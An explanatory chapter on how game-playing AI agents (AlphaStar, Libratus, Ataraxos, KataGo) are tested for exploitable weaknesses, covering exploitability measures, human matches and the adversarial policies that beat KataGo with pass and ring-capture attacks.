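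The experiment was only partly blind, because everyone who opted in knew they might meet AlphaStar. After an earlier version had played 50 games with each race, players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In the replays, they saw actions that would be extremely difficult or impossible for a person, even though DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind stopped that part of the test while the agent's rating was still rising, and used several accounts for the final version to make it harder to identify.

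Anonymity also prevents the kind of learning that helped the ten-win team in OpenAI's Arena. A player who beats AlphaStar with an unusual attack doesn't know it was AlphaStar, can't ask for a rematch to see whether the attack works again, and can't tell other players where to try it. Few opponents will therefore use a method designed to beat the agent, even if one would work. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

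The lack of repeated games may also make the agent look stronger, because each opponent meets an unfamiliar style for the first time. In an announced test, opponents can get used to the style, but the score then depends on how long they have practised and how much they share what they learn. A developer who wants to estimate ordinary performance has good reason to keep the agent anonymous at first. To look for blind spots, the developer then has to tell players what they are facing and let them play the same frozen agent repeatedly.

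Experts who knew they were watching AlphaStar still saw faults after the ladder test. MaNa said that as a professional he could spot some of its weaknesses, and Dave Churchill, who researches artificial intelligence for StarCraft, thought it was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. Neither described a particular position or attack in these comments. MaNa had found a particular attack in January, when he used a warp prism in his sixth game against AlphaStar, knowing he was playing a machine.

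## Poker and Stratego: agents that must play at random

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five chose their actions at random according to probabilities, in games where each side sees only part of what the other is doing. Good play in poker and the board game Stratego requires this kind of randomness, because a player whose choices follow a fixed pattern reveals hidden cards or pieces.

Random play makes mistakes harder to recognise. A poker move may be right if the player makes it a third of the time but wrong if the player makes it every time, so testers need either a great many hands or access to the agent's probabilities.

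### Why a predictable player loses

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so a perfect player could make the same best move whenever a position recurs. But in rock-paper-scissors, the players choose at the same time, and any fixed choice loses to an opponent who expects it.

Score a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and suppose an agent plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. Against an opponent who always plays paper, its average result is

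0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × (+1) = −0.1

The agent would break even against constant rock and gain 0.1 points a game against constant scissors, so the best response is constant paper, to which it loses 0.1 points a game. An agent's exploitability is how far its average score against a best response falls below the value of the game. The value here is zero, so this agent's exploitability is 0.1 points a game. An agent that always plays rock loses every game to paper and has an exploitability of 1. One that plays each option at random a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

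A weakness of 0.1 points per game is hard to detect from results. Over 20 games, the opponent who always plays paper expects to gain 2 points, but luck typically moves the total by about 3.7. The expected gain exceeds the 95% margin of error only after about 270 games.

Bluffing in poker follows the same logic. In a simplified example, the pot holds $100, and the first player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. They can bet $100 or give up. The second player, who can't see the hand, then calls (matches the bet) or folds (gives up the pot).

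- If the first player bets only with good hands, the second player always folds. The first player wins the $100 pot half the time, an average of $50.
- If the first player bets with every hand, the second player always calls. The first player wins $200 half the time and loses $100 the other half, which again averages $50.
- If the first player bets with every good hand and half of the worthless ones, a third of the bets are bluffs. Calling then wins $200 one time in three and loses $100 two times in three, so it gains nothing. The first player averages $75 whatever the second player does.

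Betting with a worthless hand is therefore neither right nor wrong in itself, because its value depends on how often the player does it.

### Libratus against four professionals

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. In this two-player form of poker, each player has two private cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips. Up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Communications of the ACM reports that the team scrapped its previous program, Claudico, after professionals beat it.

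In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in this form of the game. The four shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they split the rest according to how much better each did than the worst of the four.

Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about 17,600 big blinds in total, and it beat each player individually. The big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets that start each hand, and researchers use it as the unit for poker results. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, Science, 2018) reports a p-value of 0.0002, which is the probability that luck would produce a margin at least this large if the two sides were equal. The calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match.

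In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Brown says that his team also gave the professionals a log each evening of the cards Libratus had held in every hand. Normally a player sees the opponent's cards in perhaps a third of hands. The match averaged 6,000 hands a day, so the logs could have shown the players how often Libratus bluffed with each size of bet. A perfectly balanced strategy loses nothing when the opponent learns these frequencies, so sharing the logs was a demanding test of balance. But even the match's 120,000 hands covered only a tiny part of a game with 10¹⁶¹ decision points.

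Libratus surprised the professionals with its overbets, or bets larger than the pot. Brown recalls that people usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, or $150 if they felt adventurous, while Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. A question-and-answer session with the two researchers, reproduced by The Winnower (2017), puts the maximum lower, at 20 times the pot. Players with the second-best possible hand sat for five minutes wondering whether to call.

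The simplified game shows why large bets can work. If the first player bets $1,000 instead of $100, the second player must risk $1,000 to win $1,100. Bluffs can then make up 48% of the first player's bets instead of 33%, which raises the average gain from $75 to about $95. A player who makes huge bets only with good hands gets no such benefit, because the opponent folds. According to Brown, top players had avoided overbets because they associated them with bad players, much as Go experts had dismissed the idea behind AlphaGo's move 37 because it looked like a beginner's mistake. Many top poker players adopted overbets after the match.

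### Repairs every night

Libratus's prepared strategy for the first two betting rounds covered many bet sizes, but not all, and the program rounded any other bet to the nearest size covered. If it rounded a bet of $150 to $100, its response might be wrong, and an opponent who noticed could keep betting $150 to exploit the error.

After each day's play, the program chose three first-round bet sizes, favoring those that the professionals had used most and that were furthest from any size in its strategy. It calculated responses on a supercomputer overnight and added those that were ready by morning. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* describes this as fixing holes in the program's own strategy, whereas earlier learning systems for poker had mostly tried to exploit the opponent's weaknesses.

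Deep Blue's engineers also made repairs overnight, but they had to find the fault and rewrite the code themselves. Brown and Sandholm's algorithm could fill gaps in the program's responses to unusual bet sizes without human help, and each repair improved the program against any opponent who used that bet size. The method relied on the professionals to show where repairs were needed, and it would not have detected other kinds of weakness.

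The repairs also made the match harder to interpret as a test. Libratus changed overnight, so a method that worked against it one day might fail the next. The final margin reflects the combined performance of the program and its nightly repairs, so it does not directly estimate how the first day's version would have done against opponents with 20 days to study it.

### How Libratus chose its moves

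Dharna and colleagues call Libratus "neural-network-based", but Brown and Sandholm's Science paper does not support this. The only neural network they mention belongs to DeepStack, a rival poker program. They describe three parts of Libratus: a strategy calculated in advance, a solver that refines it during play, and the nightly repairs. Libratus is therefore not a classical program, since people did not write its strategy, nor a learned agent in the sense used so far, since no neural network chose its moves.

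The program calculated its advance strategy by playing simulated hands against itself. For each decision it kept a running total, called regret, of how much better each choice would have done than its average choice. It then favoured choices with high regret.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works under a common version of the rule, in which the program plays each choice in proportion to its positive regret. Suppose the program starts with equal probabilities and the opponent plays paper. Rock would have scored −1, paper 0 and scissors +1, while the program's average score was 0. Only scissors has positive regret, so the program plays it next. If the opponent now plays rock, the total regrets become 0 for rock, 2 for paper and 1 for scissors, and the program plays paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. Its probabilities keep changing, but if both sides learn this way, each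 side's average probabilities over many games approach one-third for each choice.

Full-scale poker is too large for this calculation, so Libratus first solved a simplified game that grouped similar hands and bets together. From the third betting round onwards, it solved the rest of the deal again during play, without grouping similar hands. This is difficult because the right strategy depends on which cards the opponent is likely to hold, which in turn depends on how the opponent has played so far.

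A simple solver assumes that the opponent has followed the strategy the program computed in advance. Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe because an opponent can exploit the assumption by playing differently. Their safe method looks for a strategy that leaves the opponent no better off than before, whatever hand they hold, though in practice it works from estimates.

They compared the methods on three smaller forms of poker where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The unsafe method cut exploitability from 91 to 6 thousandths of a big blind per hand in one game, but raised it from 41 to 397 in another. The safe method cut it to less than a quarter in all three games. Libratus used the safe method for most of its calculations, but used the unsafe one when it first reached the third round.

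### Strong programs that lose more than folding every hand

A few weeks before the Libratus match, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) tested several of the strongest earlier programs for the same game. In the 2016 computer poker competition, the top three programs had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. Lisý and Bowling found that each program they tested could lose more than 3.18 big blinds per hand to an opponent built to exploit it, over four times the 0.75 that a player loses by folding every hand.

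Their measure, called local best response, is a program that plays poker against the agent and has access to the agent's probabilities. It works as follows:

1. It begins by treating every pair of cards the agent could hold as equally likely. There are 1,326 pairs in a full deck, less those that include a card it can see.
2. After each action by the agent, it updates these probabilities. If a strong hand and a weak hand were equally likely, and the agent raises with the strong one 90% of the time and the weak one 30%, a raise makes the strong hand 75% likely.
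3. For each bet it could make, it calculates how often the agent would fold. It assumes that if the agent does not fold, neither player will bet again.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected winnings, or folds if none is positive.

Because the measure plays legal poker, it can't win more on average than a true best response. Its winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and the bound depends heavily on which bets the researchers let it use:

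| Program tested | Fold or call only | 56 bet sizes in every round | 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

The figures are the tested program's average losses, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response does much better when it waits to bet, because it looks only one action ahead and otherwise makes large bets too early. Testing Hyperborean 2013 only with bets in every round would have shown a loss of at least 619, although the program could lose more than eight times as much.

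The measure can also miss a weakness completely. Lisý and Bowling tried it on another program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy covered only a few bet sizes. When they restricted local best response to those sizes, it lost 536 thousandths per hand, although a full best response under the same restriction would have won 90. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403.

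The programs grouped similar hands and played them identically, which caused most of the losses in the table. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four by this measure, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition, so a program can beat an opponent and still be more exploitable.

Brown and Sandholm describe a related conflict in designing Libratus. When they removed rarely used actions from the strategy it computed in advance, a loss of 8 ± 15 against their previous program became a win of 18 ± 21. Although those ranges overlap, Brown and Sandholm say the change generally helps against opponents that don't adapt, but makes the program more predictable and so easier to exploit.

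Lisý and Bowling did not test Libratus, which probably had less of the weakness they found because it avoided grouping hands during actual play. Its win over the professionals by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand can't confirm this, because that margin doesn't limit how much Libratus might lose to a best response. Programs that can lose more than 3,000 thousandths per hand had finished a competition within 24 of each other.

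### Training a best response

Local best response depends on a poker-specific assumption about how the rest of the hand will go. Timbers and colleagues, whose trained adversary beat an AlphaZero-style Go program, replaced that assumption with a neural network that learns the value of each situation against one particular agent. They froze the agent so that it became a fixed part of the environment, like the dealer's shuffle, and the adversary could learn by trial and error. In games with hidden information, the adversary's search samples the agent's possible cards according to how likely they are, given the agent's action probabilities and its actions so far.

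The researchers first checked the method on two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, where they could calculate the most an opponent could win. Using neural networks, the method found between 86% and 97% of those winnings. The researchers also trained an ordinary learned agent for Leduc poker. It lost an average of 0.72 points a game to a strong strategy, less than a third of the 2.39 it could lose to the best possible opponent. That figure, its exploitability, was slightly worse than the 2.37 for an agent that moves completely at random.

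Timbers and colleagues compared their learned method with local best response on a large version of Texas hold'em. Against an agent that acts at random, the learned method found 99% of the available winnings and local best response found 65%. Against an agent that always calls, the learned method found 69% and local best response found 99%, because this agent behaves as local best response assumes. A tester can use both attacks and keep the higher result, since each gives a lower bound on how much the agent can be made to lose.

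*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) applied a learned attack to agents for a collectible card game. ByteRL, the champion program, chooses its moves from a neural network without search. Rubin's agent samples possible cards for the opponent, considers plans for its whole turn and averages a network's estimates of the results. One version of it won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. But after 250 rounds of training, an attacker won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the search agent.

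ByteRL's exploitability was at least 0.40 on the decks tested, and the search agent's was at least 0.12, on the scale used for OpenAI Five, which has a maximum of 0.5. A tester who saw only the direct match would have thought the two agents were equally strong.

The 28-point comparison is imperfect, partly because the search agent's settings differed between the direct match and the attack. In the direct match, it considered 64 possible sets of hidden cards and did not know what was in the opponent's deck. In the attack, it considered 16 and knew the deck, which had helped it in other matches. The attacker won more often, 69.3% of the time, against a version that considered 64 sets. Rubin ran the attack only once against each agent, so some of these differences may be due to chance. He did not attack the version that beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 official games, which he says is probably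 more exploitable than those he tested.

### Ataraxos and the hidden pieces of Stratego

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each on a 10-by-10 board, then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the pieces are, and usually the lower-ranked one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy's Flag or leaving the opponent without a legal move. A player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible pairs of private cards in Texas hold'em, so a program can't consider every arrangement as Libratus considered every hand.

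*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego agent trained entirely through self-play. One network arranges its pieces, another chooses its moves, and a third estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible identities for those pieces, plays out its options with the move network controlling both sides, and raises the probabilities of the options that did best. It then picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

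The agent also samples its starting arrangement and chooses at random whether to mirror it left to right. About two-thirds of the time, it surrounds its Flag with Bombs, which defeat most attackers. If it always did so, an opponent would know to look for that pattern.

The developers had to prevent training from removing this variety. They penalised the networks for becoming too predictable and gradually reduced the penalty. When they reduced it too quickly, the agent improved rapidly at first but lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

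### Twenty games against Pim Niemeijer

Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, who had won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. They told him the agent would not adapt to his play, so he knew any weakness he found would still be there in the next game. They spread 20 games over three weeks to give him time to rest and prepare. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

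Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win. Niemeijer earned $1,300 of a possible $3,000. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought the agent's inability to adapt was a large handicap.

This match was in several respects a better search for weaknesses than the Libratus match. Ataraxos was frozen, and its opponent knew that. But the payments rewarded results rather than discoveries. A player who loses a game to learn how the agent responds to an odd arrangement gives up as much as $100, and gets it back only if the information helps him win later.

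The researchers report a p-value below 0.00026 for whether Ataraxos was more likely to win than lose. The number follows from the 16 games that had a winner. If each side had been equally likely to win, the probability of at least 15 wins for Ataraxos would be

(16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ = 17 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00026

There are 16 ways to win exactly 15 games and one way to win all 16. Like the estimates from OpenAI's Arena, the p-value calculation assumes independent games and a constant chance of winning. Sokota and colleagues say these assumptions were far from true, because Niemeijer was adapting to the agent and people change their strategies from game to game. The result is still strong evidence that Ataraxos was better than Niemeijer over those three weeks, but the p-value doesn't measure the strength of that evidence exactly.

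After the series, players at the 2025 Stratego World Championship tried the agent. It won 38 games and lost two, against a wider range of opponents and styles. These games add evidence about its average-case performance, but people playing only occasional games had less opportunity to find a way to beat it and use it again.

The results of an earlier agent, DeepMind's DeepNash, show how much opponents and conditions can matter. It won 42 of 50 counted games on a Stratego website in 2022. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost nine, and most of the top-ranked players who faced it beat it. Sokota and colleagues point out that the website's opponents were far below the highest level and did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. They have an interest in the comparison, but their point fits the earlier concern about AlphaStar's anonymous games. They asked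 to play Ataraxos against DeepNash, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

Players who faced Ataraxos said it seemed unnaturally lucky, with the right pieces always in the right places. They also noticed bluffs that people consider too risky. As with Libratus's overbets, a tester can't tell whether one such bluff is a mistake just by seeing it once, and Ataraxos may not repeat it in a similar position.

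### What 20 games leave untested

One loss in 20 games is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 22%, using the same 95% bound as for OpenAI Five and assuming independent games. A larger problem is that a weakness may not appear often enough for anyone to recognise it. Suppose a faulty response depends on a particular arrangement that arises in only one game in 20. Niemeijer would have a 64% chance of meeting it at least once in the series but only a 26% chance of meeting it at least twice, so he might never learn whether his first success was luck.

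Small weaknesses that arise in every game would also be hard to detect, as with the rock-paper-scissors player. Local best response and the learned attack on poker both require the agent's probabilities, but Niemeijer could see only its moves.

Barrage Stratego, a smaller form of the game with eight pieces a side, provides some evidence about longer practice. A version of Ataraxos without search beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with three draws. He then played another 50 games against a version with search that arranged its pieces in the same way, and lost by 31 to 14, with five draws. Whatever he had learned about its arrangements did not make up for its better moves. But we cannot measure how much he had learned, because he did not play all 100 games against the same frozen agent.

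The belief network may have a blind spot. It trained only on games that Ataraxos played against itself, so it estimates the hidden pieces as if the opponent arranges and moves pieces the way Ataraxos does. The developers tried to make it cope better with unfamiliar play by randomly disabling parts of it during training. An opponent could still try arrangements that Ataraxos would almost never use, then move the pieces in ways that suggest a more common arrangement. Brown and Sandholm's unsafe solver relied on a similar assumption about its opponent, and its exploitability fell in two games but rose almost tenfold in another.

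Another safeguard limits how far the search can move from the move network's probabilities. With this limit removed, the agent's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 it achieved without search. The search had begun to exploit quirks in the move network that other opponents did not share. The agent's search can therefore fail when its assumptions about the opponent are wrong, although the limit prevented this failure in the version that Niemeijer played.

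Ataraxos did not face an adversary trained to beat it in either the series or the championship games. Sokota and colleagues have published their code, and training the agent cost less than $8,000, so other researchers could afford to train such an adversary. Rubin's attacker needed 50 rounds of training to win about 90% of its games against ByteRL, the champion at a different game.

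## KataGo: a weakness found by machine and used by people

Unlike Ataraxos, the Go program KataGo has faced a program trained only to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) describe an adversary that won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting they rate well above the best human players. A beginner could beat the same adversary. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the adversary's method from its game records and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without a computer's help.

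KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program. David Wu had released it in 2019, and amateurs and professionals had practised against it and analysed games with it ever since.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

The project grew out of a position the researchers built by hand. Black's stones stand in several separate columns, and Black wins by joining them all, which traps a large white group. If White plays between two columns, Black must join those two immediately. A beginner could follow this rule, but KataGo, playing both sides, lost with Black 40% of the time. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, wrote in a message quoted in Marcus's *David beats Go-liath* that a hand-built position had convinced the team that KataGo had major blind spots.

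Such a position might never arise in a real game. To find weaknesses that could appear in play, the team trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they did not use its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has roughly the same access. During a game the adversary could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

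The adversary played all its training games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because learning from both sides would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The team also changed the tree search to use the adversary's network for its own moves and KataGo's network for the replies, instead of using one network to predict both players' moves, as in self-play.

In an invented example, the adversary considers a move that would let its opponent capture some of its stones. An ordinary search would mostly explore the capture and therefore reject the move. But if KataGo's network gives the capture a probability of only 2%, about 98 of every 100 lines the adversary simulates continue with another reply, so its search rates the move highly. The adversary can therefore learn moves that would lose to anyone who made the capture.

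This method predicts how KataGo would play without search. To predict exactly how KataGo plays with search, the adversary would have to run KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the adversary's own search tree, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. The team mostly used the prediction without search.

An untrained adversary would lose almost every game to KataGo at full strength, so in the longer of two training runs the team started it against weak early versions of KataGo. They moved to a later version each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the newest network playing without search, they let KataGo search and raised its visits in steps from 2 to 131,072 per move.

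That run took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. KataGo's own training had taken at least 15,881, so the adversary used at most 14% as much computing. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues report the amount of computing because anyone with enough of it could beat KataGo by training a better program. They also wanted to see the adversary lose to players whom KataGo beats, as evidence that it was exploiting a specific weakness.

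### The pass attack

The shorter run cost only 0.13% as much as KataGo's training. Its adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, a setting at which KataGo plays about as well as a weak professional. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, explain how it won:

1. The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board.
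2. It places a few stones inside KataGo's area, where a person would consider them dead.
3. It passes. KataGo, apparently far ahead, also passes, which ends the game.
4. The computer counts the score. An empty region belongs to a player only if no enemy stone borders it. The adversary's corner counts in full, but its loose stones border the empty points in KataGo's much larger area, so those points count for nobody.

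KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. On average, its network predicted that it would win by about 135 points just before it lost by about 86.

Some Go players did not accept this as a real weakness, because people remove dead stones before scoring, and KataGo would then have won. Lan and colleagues also wrote that the adversary could not beat KataGo "under realistic judgments".

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was set to play by. Its network receives the scoring rules as an input, and they had switched off the optional settings that make it pass early to suit human opponents. Wu estimated that games under these exact rules made up a few per cent of KataGo's training data, or 10% to 20% if games under slightly different rules are included.

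The reply shows that KataGo made a mistake, but the mistake was about when to end a game under one scoring system, and it reveals little about how well KataGo judges a fight. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar failure in their own AlphaZero agent. KataGo also stopped losing to this adversary when it used a small search of 32 visits per move.

The team then wrote a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But the patch can also force KataGo to play in a seki, a local standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to play and lost by 25.5.

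### The cyclic attack on the board

The longer training run, against the patched program, produced an adversary that wins by capturing stones. A group's liberties are the empty points next to its stones, and a player captures the group by filling them all. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

The adversary targets a group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed ring around some of the adversary's own. The team's Go expert analysed a typical game, in which the adversary played White and KataGo had 1,600 visits per move. White opened poorly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 White started a small square group, which a person would judge dead, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere White played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

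From move 74, White used the "dead" stones to help surround KataGo's group in that corner, which formed a ring. The encirclement took more than 100 moves. The expert suspects that KataGo left some of White's moves unanswered because it was already so strong in the area. Until White's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. After that, the ring could not escape and KataGo had no chance of recovering, though the game went on for another 109 moves.

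In the games the adversary won, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate also stayed high after its mistake against Lee Sedol, but that was at about 70% and in a single game, whereas the adversary could cause the same kind of error in almost every game it played.

The adversary's strategy gives up most of the board, which makes the results lopsided. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, published sample games in *Adversarial policies in Go*. Most of the adversary's wins there are by more than 100 points, and the two listed losses to KataGo at its largest search are by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

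The adversary learned this method slowly. About 220 million steps into training, it was attacking large groups with few liberties, most of which were not rings. It switched mainly to rings at about 270 million steps, but it struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million. As training went on, it found one very early version of KataGo harder to beat, because that version often played unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

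### Why a ring misleads the network

Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post about the attack. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, such a network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone over many layers. In Wu's example, the network takes a count of three liberties from the point east of a stone, adds the stone's own one, and passes a count of four to the west.

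This works for a group with ends, but in a closed ring the count can go all the way round and include the same liberties again. In an invented example, KataGo's ring has 6 liberties and the stones surrounding it have 8. Each side is trying to fill the other's liberties first, so KataGo is behind and needs to defend. If its network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets 12, and KataGo plays elsewhere.

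The post's author doubted that this was the whole explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu answered that KataGo solves them when there is no large ring, as his explanation predicts. He had also edited positions to break the ring while keeping the inner stones surrounded, and the misjudgement disappeared. He was over 70% confident in the general idea.

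Wang and colleagues found much the same when they changed the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game. The change broke the ring without affecting the best move or the safety of any group, yet KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. Inside the network, the clearest differences between the two positions were in a few parts of one late layer. This supports Wu's view that the ring itself causes the error, but it does not confirm that the network counts liberties in the way he describes.

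### How much search helps

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays better than any person with more than about 128 visits. With 10 million visits, it needs over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The 72% figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so chance could explain the drop from 82% but not the drop from 97.3%.

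Search also helped in individual positions. The team's expert chose ten positions in which KataGo, with about 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. Given 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But these positions came from games against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against small searches. The final version set deeper traps. When it beat KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo made the decisive mistake an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

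A Go program can easily look eight moves ahead. The search probably misses the capture because the network rates the ring as safe, so few simulations follow the moves that would capture it.

### Other programs and a beginner

Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other programs modelled on AlphaZero. These rates are low, but four of the world's top 30 professionals had lost all 20 of their games against a weaker version of ELF OpenGo. The adversary was also still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. Wu tried ring positions on both programs and on a third, MiniGo, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He thinks an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably beat that program consistently too.

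The cyclic adversary was weak against people. FAR AI's *Human games* reports that Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the pass attack's adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The team let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

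The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet a novice beats the adversary. DeepMind found similar cycles among StarCraft II strategies. This cycle is good evidence that the adversary wins by exploiting one particular weakness in KataGo. The adversary was at a slight disadvantage against people because it used KataGo's network to predict their moves, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have won it many more games.

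### Kellin Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's game records until he could carry out the attack himself. The Financial Times described him as one level below the top amateur ranking. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses his competition record to place him at about 6 dan amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. By either description, he was much stronger than most club players but not a professional.

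His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on KGS. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot available there. FAR AI does not give its number of visits. Pelrine played under the server's normal conditions and won 14 of 15 games. He captured the ring in all 15, but in the game he lost, the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine lost one game in 15. If the games were independent, the 95% upper bound on his loss rate is about 28%. The bound for the ten-win team in OpenAI's Arena was similar, but we chose that team because of its results. Pelrine was testing a method he already knew, so luck is a less likely explanation for his result.

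He then gave the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. A professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. In the nine-stone game, his encirclement had so many gaps that the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured important stones, but it did neither.

In other games, the programs' settings were known. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The KataGo network was one that Wu had trained for a tournament, and was probably at least as strong as the one the adversary had attacked. In the KataGo game, Pelrine had his inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the ring, so its mistake came later, when it failed to defend. Pelrine had surrounded the ring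 by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when it could no longer save its stones.

The attack doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, so KataGo would gain little protection from choosing its moves at random. Other players have since used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

### Why ordinary play had not revealed it

People could play KataGo bots on KGS as often as they liked and knew they were facing a machine, advantages that AlphaStar's anonymous opponents lacked. Even so, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did.

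One reason is that large rings are rare. Wu estimates that a ring not already safe for some other reason occurs in fewer than one game in 1,000. He says a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years, and is usually news when it does. Someone who played KataGo 1,000 times without aiming for a ring would expect to see at most one, and might attribute a resulting win to luck.

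KataGo had also seen few of these rings. If the same estimate holds for self-play, at most about 57,000 of its 57 million training games contained one. Wu argues that this was too few for training to favour a more complicated way of counting liberties that also works for rings.

The attack also looks senseless to anyone who doesn't know about the weakness, because the player has to give up most of the board for a group that seems dead. Someone who tried it and then checked the game with KataGo would see KataGo's estimated chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture, and would have little reason to keep trying.

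Players knew about related faults in Go programs. The programs had trouble with ladders, in which one side chases a group diagonally across the board, and sometimes failed to see that a very large group was about to die. They also misplayed some complicated openings. Wu had added hand-written code to KataGo for ladders and extra training positions for the openings. These situations come up in normal games, which is probably why people noticed these faults first. The pass attack fails under the scoring that people use, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that players would otherwise have found it long ago.

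### Two stones that should change nothing

Lan and colleagues found that adding two meaningless stones to a position could make KataGo choose a losing move. They asked amateurs to check a sample of moves, and the amateurs identified all the mistakes made by networks without search but only 70% of those made with search. The other 30% may still be mistakes, but the amateurs could not see them.

The researchers suspect that the networks depend too much on the latest moves, which they receive along with the position. When they averaged KataGo's output with its output for the same position and a reordered list of moves, attempts to mislead the network by adding one stone succeeded 58% of the time, down from 84%.

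They also found that a stronger program can be easier to mislead. KataGo beats Leela Zero in more than 99% of games. Yet adding one stone could make KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning wrong by at least 50 percentage points in 99% of games, compared with 90% for Leela Zero. KataGo's choice of moves, however, was harder to disturb than Leela Zero's.

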